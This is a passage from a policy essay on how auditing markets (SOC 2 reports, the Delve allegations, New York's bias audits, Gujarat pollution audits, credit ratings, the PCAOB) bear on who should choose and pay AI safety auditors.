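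Governments can increase demand for certificates by attaching legal privileges to them. Bank and pension fund regulators have often treated highly rated bonds more favourably than others, so a high rating is valuable even to an investor who doubts it. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows that such rules may make ratings either more or less informative, but always increase the volume of highly rated securities. Similarly, if a law allowed only certified AI systems in hospitals, a developer would want the certificate whether or not any hospital believed it. A more valuable privilege would make an auditor's sales depend less on whether it had investigated the systems it certified.

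### Auditors with a reputation to lose

The most common reply to these arguments is that a careless auditor will eventually be found out. Akerlof makes a similar point about brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying the brand again.

How well reputation keeps an auditor honest depends on what the auditor expects to gain and lose from a false pass. Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $2 million by passing a flawed system, but would lose $30 million of other business if the public found out. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the false pass is profitable. With a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is $3 million, so it isn't. Reputation can therefore work if failures come to light often enough, people trace them back to the audit, and no single client is worth too much to the auditor.

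AI does poorly on all three, because the worst failures are rare, an auditor can often say that the system changed after the audit, and there are few large clients. Bolton and colleagues also describe work by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2008), in which a rating agency repeatedly builds a good reputation through accurate ratings and then profits from it by selling inflated ones. In that model, the agency has less incentive to be truthful when more of its income comes from rating complex products. A long record of honest audits is therefore somewhat reassuring, but less so if the auditor is about to gain a much larger client.

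Repeat customers can also put some pressure on auditors to be accurate. A law firm that renews its subscription to an AI assistant every year will notice if the assistant keeps inventing court cases, and can stop trusting whoever certified it. But the firm will probably never learn whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, so its experience does little to help it judge that part of the audit.

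Product-testing laboratories are the best example of voluntary certification that works. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests products from fire doors to security cameras, and manufacturers pay for its mark. Brundage and colleagues infer from UL's history that companies will opt in and pay if people avoid products without trusted certification. If buyers did not avoid them, a manufacturer could save the fee without losing sales.

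However, UL's success is better evidence for good pass-fail checks than for rigorous audits as defined here. The result UL publishes is a pass, and *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) notes that certifiers like UL typically keep the exact test results confidential. A fire door is also much easier to certify than an AI model. Engineers can specify how long it should withstand a fire, the factory can keep making the same door, and investigators can examine the remains of one that fails. AI developers change their systems constantly, and nobody has a complete list of what a safe general-purpose model must do. A certifier like UL would probably work best for narrow AI products with well-understood faults.

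### Finding faults and winning customers

Developers have their own reasons to want a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues report that before some releases, government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Outsiders can bring skills that a company lacks, and they are under less pressure than its own staff to approve a launch on time.

The inequality already includes this motive as *bH*, the developer's share of the harm prevented. To justify the rigorous audit by itself, *bH* would have to be at least $1.98 million, twice its value in the example. The government tests don't show that developers would pay that much, since public bodies did the testing. A developer that only wants to find faults also doesn't need to publish anything. It can hire experts to attack its system, fix what they find and keep the report private. That may make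 the product safer, but it gives customers and insurers nothing to rely on.

Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that developers who pass rigorous audits gain a competitive advantage, especially when selling to governments and regulated industries. In the example, this advantage would have to be worth $980,000, or about 1 percent of the value of the release. One large contract could be worth that much, although a delay costing another 1 percent of the release's value would roughly double the amount needed.

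Moreira Tomei and colleagues offer a formula that helps show where the money might come from. A buyer who dislikes risk values an investment at its expected return minus a penalty, the standard deviation of the return (a measure of uncertainty) multiplied by the buyer's risk aversion. Suppose a hospital group with a risk aversion of 0.5 expects to gain $3 million from an AI assistant, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The assistant is worth $1 million to the group. If a rigorous audit halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $2 million, so the group would pay up to $1 million more for the audited version, and that one sale could cover the $980,000.

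The hospital group has to know that the audit was rigorous, though. If a $20,000 certificate reassures it just as much, the developer will buy the certificate. The hospital group also has to care about the same risks as the auditor. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society, and they point out that the expected return in their formula is private and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. A hospital would pay to reduce the risk of wrong diagnoses, but probably not the risk that a stranger uses the same model to attack a power station.

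Brundage and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give little priority to business customers or even to releasing products, so customers have little influence over them. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. If only the careful companies buy audits, the public remains exposed to risks from the least careful ones.

### The case for coarse grades

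A bare pass has advantages over a detailed report. A purchasing officer with an afternoon to choose between five products can use a pass, but may need an expert to interpret a ninety-page report. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that publishing less can sometimes inform the public more, because more companies agree to take part.

A mediocre company has little reason to pay for a certificate that shows it is mediocre. It may apply for a pass-fail certificate, though, because customers will group it with better companies if it passes. Harbaugh and Rasmusen work through an example in which quality is spread evenly across a scale, here 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Suppose certification costs as much as 40 points are worth.

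If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies scoring at least 80 apply. Customers assume that the rest average 40, so a company with a score of 70 would gain only 30 points from certification, which costs the equivalent of 40. If the certifier reports only whether a company scored at least 50, customers expect certified companies to average 75 and the others 25. Passing then gains a company 50 points, more than the cost, so every company above the threshold applies. The average squared error in customers' estimates of companies' scores is about half what it is when the certifier publishes exact scores.

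Under a mixed scheme, the certifier gives a plain pass to companies scoring between 40 and 80 and publishes exact scores above 80, which halves the error again. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme is always either a simple pass-fail grade or a mixture of this kind. For AI, the mixture might be a basic certificate for most developers and a detailed public report for those who want to show that they are exceptional.

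Environmental labels fit the theory well. Of the 174 voluntary labels for which Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data, only five had exact or finely divided grades, while all five mandatory labels did. In the US, for instance, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the actual figure. But five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may be more likely to require a label when quality is easy to measure.

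This argument supports publishing little, but not investigating little, because the certifier in the model measures quality perfectly whatever it tells the public. The argument is stronger for expensive audits than for cheap ones. If certification cost only 10 points in the example, companies scoring 20 or more would accept exact grades, which would tell customers far more than a pass. Exact grades do better than pass-fail certification until the cost reaches about 31 points. So a developer that has paid $2 million for a deep investigation may have a reasonable case for publishing only a pass, but one that has paid $20,000 has a weaker case for withholding its scores.

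Harbaugh and Rasmusen warn that their model does not apply where failing on one attribute is enough to fail the whole product, as with tests for hazardous chemicals. Some AI risks are similar, since a model that gives people working instructions for a biological weapon should fail even if it scores well on everything else.

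## What cheap certificates have been worth in software security and hiring AI

Few companies have bought AI safety audits, so it is hard to test directly whether developers choose the cheapest certificate when customers cannot tell audits apart. Two related markets provide some evidence. Software companies have been buying accountants' reports on their security since 2011, mostly because customers ask for them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain bias audits of software that screens job applicants.

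### What a SOC 2 report is

A hospital that stores patient records with a cloud provider cannot easily inspect the provider's security, but it can ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. A certified public accountant (CPA) produces the report by examining the provider's controls, such as the rules on who can open a database, against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs. The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and correct data processing, though a report may include only some of these. For a Type I report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

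On paper, a SOC 2 report is closer to a rigorous audit than to a pass-fail check. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the report is not a certification and that it provides as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. It describes the company's controls and gives the accountant's opinion on whether they work. Only people who know enough about the system to understand the report are supposed to receive it.

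In practice, many customers treat the report as a pass. Chio, the chief executive of Coverbase, writes that procurement teams demand the report, then relax and move on once they have it. Many software companies want one only because a contract requires it. If the customer files the report unread, a company that paid for a more thorough examination gets nothing extra for its money. A detailed report can therefore create demand for rigour only if customers read it.

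### Faster and cheaper reports

Companies used to prepare for a SOC 2 examination by collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets by hand. Dozens of vendors now sell software that can gather much of this evidence automatically from a company's systems. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, some vendors promise to finish the job in weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign the report. Some send their clients to a network of CPA firms, often small ones, and their advertising suggests thousands of reports a year.

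*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous attack on a vendor of that name, gives the most detailed account of prices. Delve's "best offer" to DeepDelver's company started at $15,000, fell to $13,000 during the sales call, and fell again to $6,000 once the company made clear that it was considering a competitor. That price included certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. Even if everything else in the package were free, the hackers' time would have cost only $30 an hour. Compliance Hub reports that Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, sells a SOC 2 package for around $5,000.

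A cheaper examination is not necessarily a worse one. Software can check the login settings of every employee, while an accountant working by hand might check a sample of 25. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* expects the work to keep getting easier and cheaper, and argues that auditors who avoid the new tools are missing an opportunity.

Accountants who do the examinations worry that the vendors' prices and deadlines leave too little time for judgement. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from a template-based provider are identical apart from the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, said mid-sized firms face intense pressure on their fees. One would expect this in a market where customers cannot see quality. But both men work for firms that compete with the cheap providers,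 and neither gives figures for how common poor reports are. Pawlicki says most companies still hire credible firms.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that companies use to prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. It raised $32 million from investors in July 2025 and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026, someone using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of those customers, accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and having audit firms sign them without real testing.

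Much of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of clients' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the analysis. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports gave the auditor's conclusions in the same words, with the same word missing from one sentence. The accuser also alleged that some conclusions predated the end of the review period, and that more than 99 percent of Delve's recent clients had gone through one of two audit firms.

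DeepDelver also describes the process from the customer's side. The software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents, all of which the customer could accept with a few clicks. A public web page listing the company's security measures was complete before anyone had done any work. The writer admits that their company knew some of the policies it was adopting were false but did not have time to rewrite them, and that the web page helped it win business. This is one anonymous account, but if it is true, the company could see that the check meant little and went ahead anyway, which fits the prediction better than anything else in the case.

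Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions. It says customers can bring their own auditor, and that other vendors also use the firms in its network. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for correcting, and says that companies following the same standards will naturally have similar reports. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

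The figure of 493 out of 494 is weaker evidence than it looks. Auditors' opinions follow standard wording, and a repeated typing error shows only that the reports came from the same template. An honest auditor could test 494 companies and use one template for every report. The most serious accusation against Delve is that auditors reached their conclusions before seeing the evidence. Delve itself says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors independently test the controls. This could be harmless if the draft contained only the customer's description of its own system, which the customer normally writes.

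Whatever the explanation, an ordinary customer was unlikely to notice the similarity, because the reports are confidential and each customer sees only those of its own suppliers. A leak made it possible to compare hundreds of them.

### What happened to Delve afterwards

By early April, Delve had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Delve also dropped some audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. One founder admitted to poor quality but not to fraud, saying that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

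No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on the allegations by early December 2026.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three Delve customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to rival vendors. Simplify's *Delve Technologies* reports that LiteLLM, which was also dealing with a malware incident, said it would recertify through Vanta and find its own independent auditor.

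Delve lost customers because a leak and a public accusation damaged its reputation, not because someone reading a report had spotted a problem. Their departure shows that companies will avoid a discredited certificate. It is much weaker evidence that they will pay for a more thorough one, since a customer could switch to Vanta for about $5,000. Of the four companies, only LiteLLM is reported to have said anything about choosing a different auditor.

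### The accounting profession's response

In April 2026, the AICPA published ethics guidance on accountants' dealings with software vendors. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains which arrangements could threaten an auditor's independence. For example, a vendor might set the auditor's fee when it sells the examination as part of a package, impose a fixed deadline, or provide a large share of the auditor's clients. Advertising a "100% pass rate" may also break the profession's rules.

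Referrals are a problem because they make a single client's result matter to the auditor's whole business. Suppose a small firm earns $2,000 from each report and gets 500 clients a year from one vendor. If a client fails its audit and the vendor objects, the firm risks losing $1 million a year, not just $2,000.

The AICPA also relies on peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. In May it warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs, such as timelines that look unreasonable, may compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for different clients, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work does not meet professional standards. The AICPA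 planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on 1 June.

This lets reviewers make the comparison that customers cannot, and check the testing as well as the wording. But the consequences are fairly mild, as a firm may have to improve its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished reports. Peer review also misses firms that never enrolled. Pawlicki says unenrolled or unlicensed people who sign fraudulent reports are breaking state law, so it is up to the states to stop them. In June, Kelly (2026) was still warning company boards in *Boardroom* about "audit mills" that sell cheap and easy SOC reports.

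The AICPA has also proposed changes to SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes an October draft that would merge overlapping criteria and make reports easier to understand. It would also add "points of focus" on AI, including model monitoring, management of training data, data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) and prompt manipulation (tricking a model through its inputs). The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier. In November, the AICPA proposed separate changes to the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA is also working with an AI insurance start-up on a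 certificate for AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

More customers might read the reports if they were clearer, and an accountant who follows the new points of focus will at least ask about AI. But under the existing criteria, points of focus are guidance, and the accountant does not have to assess each one. The proposals would do little to stop a software company from choosing the cheapest accounting firm.

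### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires a short audit. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that ranks CVs, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

For the main calculation, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the software selects, for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If the software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30 and 21 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7. When the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above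 the median.

In discrimination cases, US lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies with the audit requirement by publishing it. Unlike a typical pass-fail check, the audit therefore gives the public actual figures. But the auditor does not have to find out whether the software picks good workers, whether it disadvantages older or disabled people, or why a ratio is low. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

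Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas sells AI audits, collected audits conducted under the law and built a program that runs the required tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they raise concerns about the reliability of the data and about which groups the audits include.

Pooled data can hide a problem even when the arithmetic is right. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same software, as long as the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

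| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 300 | 180 | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 300 | 360 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 600 | 540 | 0.9 |

Employer A could publish the ratio of 0.9, and a woman applying there could not know that the employer's own ratio was 0.6.

### Who decides whether the law applies

An employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40 percent of its decision on the software's score and 60 percent on an interview can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders rarely know how an employer weighs these factors.

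For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or just under 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because they may not have used hiring software or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

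Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring software treats groups fairly evenly, but employers with bad results could have avoided publishing them by no longer using the software or by deciding that they were not covered by the law. Not disclosing a result is similarly ambiguous in DeMarzo and colleagues' model of voluntary testing.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed. The law did not clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors largely settled these questions themselves. The interviewees disagreed widely about what a legitimate auditor should do, and Groves and colleagues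 identified four roles that auditors were playing. An employer comparing quotes could therefore be looking at quite different services, all sold as the bias audit the law requires.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same number and found 17 cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

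The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reprinted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Job applicants were often unaware that software was screening them, so they had little reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little to look for violations on its own and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

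*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that fines start at $500. They can reach $1,500 for each later violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using software for a year without an audit could in theory cost almost $550,000. But if the city caught only one violator in 17, the expected fine would be about $32,000 even at the maximum rate, and most employers have never had a review. Some employers could reasonably have expected to save money by ignoring the law.

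### Fraud and legal but shallow audits

If the allegations against Delve are true, they describe fraud, which stricter licensing and peer review could help prevent. But a shallow audit can be legal. For example, a software company can buy a SOC 2 report that covers security but not privacy, and employer A can publish its pooled ratio of 0.9. Catching dishonest auditors would not make either audit deeper. That would require customers to ask for more or a regulator to set a stricter standard.

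The prediction about AI developers concerns honest but shallow audits, so the fee pressure on SOC 2 firms is more relevant to it than the alleged fraud. Local Law 144 is a less direct test because the employers did not choose freely whether to be audited. But it shows that a legal duty may not create much demand for audits when companies decide for themselves whether the duty applies.

The people at risk also differ. A company that relies on a poor SOC 2 report may lose its own customers' data, which gives it a reason to read the next report more carefully. A job applicant has no say in which audit an employer buys, and in this respect is more like someone harmed by an AI system they have never used.

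Security controls and impact ratios are also much easier to check than whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so customers may find it even harder to recognise a good AI safety audit. The small number of frontier developers could help, because a journalist could compare all their published audits in a few days. Nobody outside the profession can do this with thousands of confidential SOC 2 reports.

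## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Software companies usually hire the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports, and New York employers can hire their own bias auditors. In this arrangement, called auditee-pays, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor comes from an experiment with factories in India.

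### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Normally the factory hires and pays the auditor. On paper, a team may audit no more than 15 factories a year, a firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

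Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but the full set of visits and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

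The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

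Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported only 7 percent of readings above the limit, but 59 percent were above it on the repeat visits. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust figures fell just below the limit, where a factory would pass without standing out. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings.

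Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty factories account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.14 if the most extreme half a percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst factories were the ones that cut their pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10 percent for readings just over the limit.

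### Why the experiment cannot show which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing figures if nobody checked them. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory bill would have to skimp on testing.

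Some evidence hints at the separate effects. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. After a repeat visit to one of their clients, auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those factories too. But neither comparison was randomised. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on an 80 percent fall in false reports.

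The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that cost at $1,300 per factory, including extra monitoring and pollution controls, and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions and that over a longer period auditors might collude with the people who check them.

Checking an AI audit would be harder than resampling a chimney. Chimney samples taken ten days apart should give similar figures, but two teams investigating an AI developer may reasonably look in different places. A second team could still rerun some of the first auditor's tests and check whether the first auditor's records support its conclusions.

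Random checks deter an auditor less when it has few clients. If each audit has a one in five chance of a repeat check, an auditor that falsifies ten audits has an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked, compared with 49 percent for an auditor that falsifies three. Since there are few frontier developers, an AI regulator would do better to recheck part of every audit.

### What competition does to examiners

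If customers choose their examiner, fixing the fee may lead examiners to compete more on leniency, because they can no longer compete on price. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and sets the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The fee is small compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs. Servicing and repairs on one popular model cost its owner over $2,200 a year, about half of which is gross profit for the garage. Owners are 11 percent less likely to return to the garage the next year if their car fails.

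*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars fail, so one more rival leads to a pass for roughly one in 100 cars that should fail.

The study was observational, but Bennett and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They controlled for neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. They also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities. These garages have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when they had more rivals nearby. Competition had a stronger effect on leniency for cars whose test results are easier to manipulate.

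New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. The same could happen in AI, where many people want the number of auditors to grow quickly. A new auditor with no reputation and few clients has more to gain from being lenient.

The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds, but a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely correlated with bond prices. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Companies it rated as risky were 7.7 times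 as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when there was little competition, but only 2.2 times as likely when there was a lot.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

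The emissions study is the better guide to what happens when those being inspected can easily switch inspectors. The effect it found is small for each extra rival, but it appears even though New York inspects its garages and can revoke their licences. In 2010, the state revoked 66 and suspended 109.

### An overseer for auditors whom companies still pay

Publicly traded US companies hire and pay their own financial auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, those auditors have answered to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation created by the law. The PCAOB sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and samples of their work, and can punish firms that fall short. Companies still choose their auditors, but the auditors have to satisfy the PCAOB as well as the client.

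Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. A government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Some evidence suggests that US financial audits are getting better. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of the firms they inspected in 2025. But the PCAOB is reporting on the field it oversees, and fewer recorded faults could reflect better audits, more lenient inspections or a different choice of files. Measuring the PCAOB's effect would require comparing similar audits with and without its inspections.

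The PCAOB gets most of its money from an annual fee on public companies and on brokers and dealers, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. This fee is a working example of a levy, although it funds the overseer, not the audits. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) reports that the fee raised $280.3 million from companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers in 2026.

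A levy has not protected the PCAOB from political pressure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. For 2026, the SEC approved a budget of $362 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4 percent. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other board members' pay by 42 percent. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the large firms that the PCAOB inspects. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that a new administration often replaces the board.

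The PCAOB has since proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August, it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Closing the office looks like a change for the worse, because investors are the main people who rely on financial audits, though other offices may take over some of its work.

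In November, the board approved a five-year strategy and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board wants to redesign its inspections to spot poor audits sooner, and to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An AI overseer should not wait for demonstrable damage before it enforces its rules, because the worst AI failures are rare and it might punish almost nobody until it was too late to prevent one.

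### Five ways to pay for an AI audit

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Most alternatives for AI are therefore untested on a large scale.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gains from leniency | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays with disclosure | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor | Auditor still wants to please the client |
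| Levy-funded pool | Developer or the pool's managers | All developers | Developer, and the auditor if the developer chooses | Someone must set the right fee |
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer or a levy | Developer | Auditors need time to learn unfamiliar systems |
| Payment by insurers | Insurer | Insurer, through premiums | Developer, and an insurer competing for its business | Insurer ignores harm it does not cover |
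| Public auditors | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Developer, and a government that favours its own industry | Large permanent staff |

**Auditee-pays with disclosure** is the easiest to start because it needs little new money and no new institution. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work on standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable result. They also want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. Disclosure can at least give readers grounds for suspicion, for example when a developer approached five auditors and published one report. But if readers learn that a client provides 40 percent of an auditor's income, they still cannot tell how much this changed the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also say that other payment models urgently need exploration.

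With a **levy-funded pool**, developers pay whether or not they choose a thorough auditor. If ten developers each need a $2 million audit every year and a fifth of the work is repeated, the total is $24 million, or $2.4 million each if they share it equally. A developer can no longer save money by choosing a $20,000 check. In the earlier example, a rigorous audit saved the developer $1 million in expected harm, so it would now accept one if its staff time and any delay cost less than $1 million.

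However, the developer would still prefer a lenient auditor to a strict one. If it could choose any auditor in the pool, the auditors would have much the same incentive to be lenient as New York's garages. The people running the pool would also have to set the fee high enough to cover real work, and keep raising it as tests became more expensive. The Gujarat experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

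**Assignment by a regulator** addresses this problem more directly. An auditor does not lose a client by reporting a serious fault, because the developer cannot hire or dismiss auditors. The developer still gains from leniency and might offer the auditor a bribe or a future job, so the regulator has to check the auditor's work. The regulator also has to resist developers who lobby to remove strict auditors from its list.

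Reassigning auditors frequently would waste money. If an auditor spends $500,000 learning how a developer's systems and records work, changing auditors every year repeats that cost annually. A three-year term reduces it to about $167,000 a year. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex clients. A fixed term that the developer cannot end or extend would keep most of the benefit of assignment.

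**Insurers** lose money when an auditor misses a fault that leads to a claim, so they have an unusually strong reason to want accurate audits. But they lose only what the policy covers. Suppose an accident would cause $5 billion of harm, the policy pays at most $50 million, and an audit lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent. The audit is worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would not pay $2 million for it. An insurer might also be lenient with a developer to win its business.

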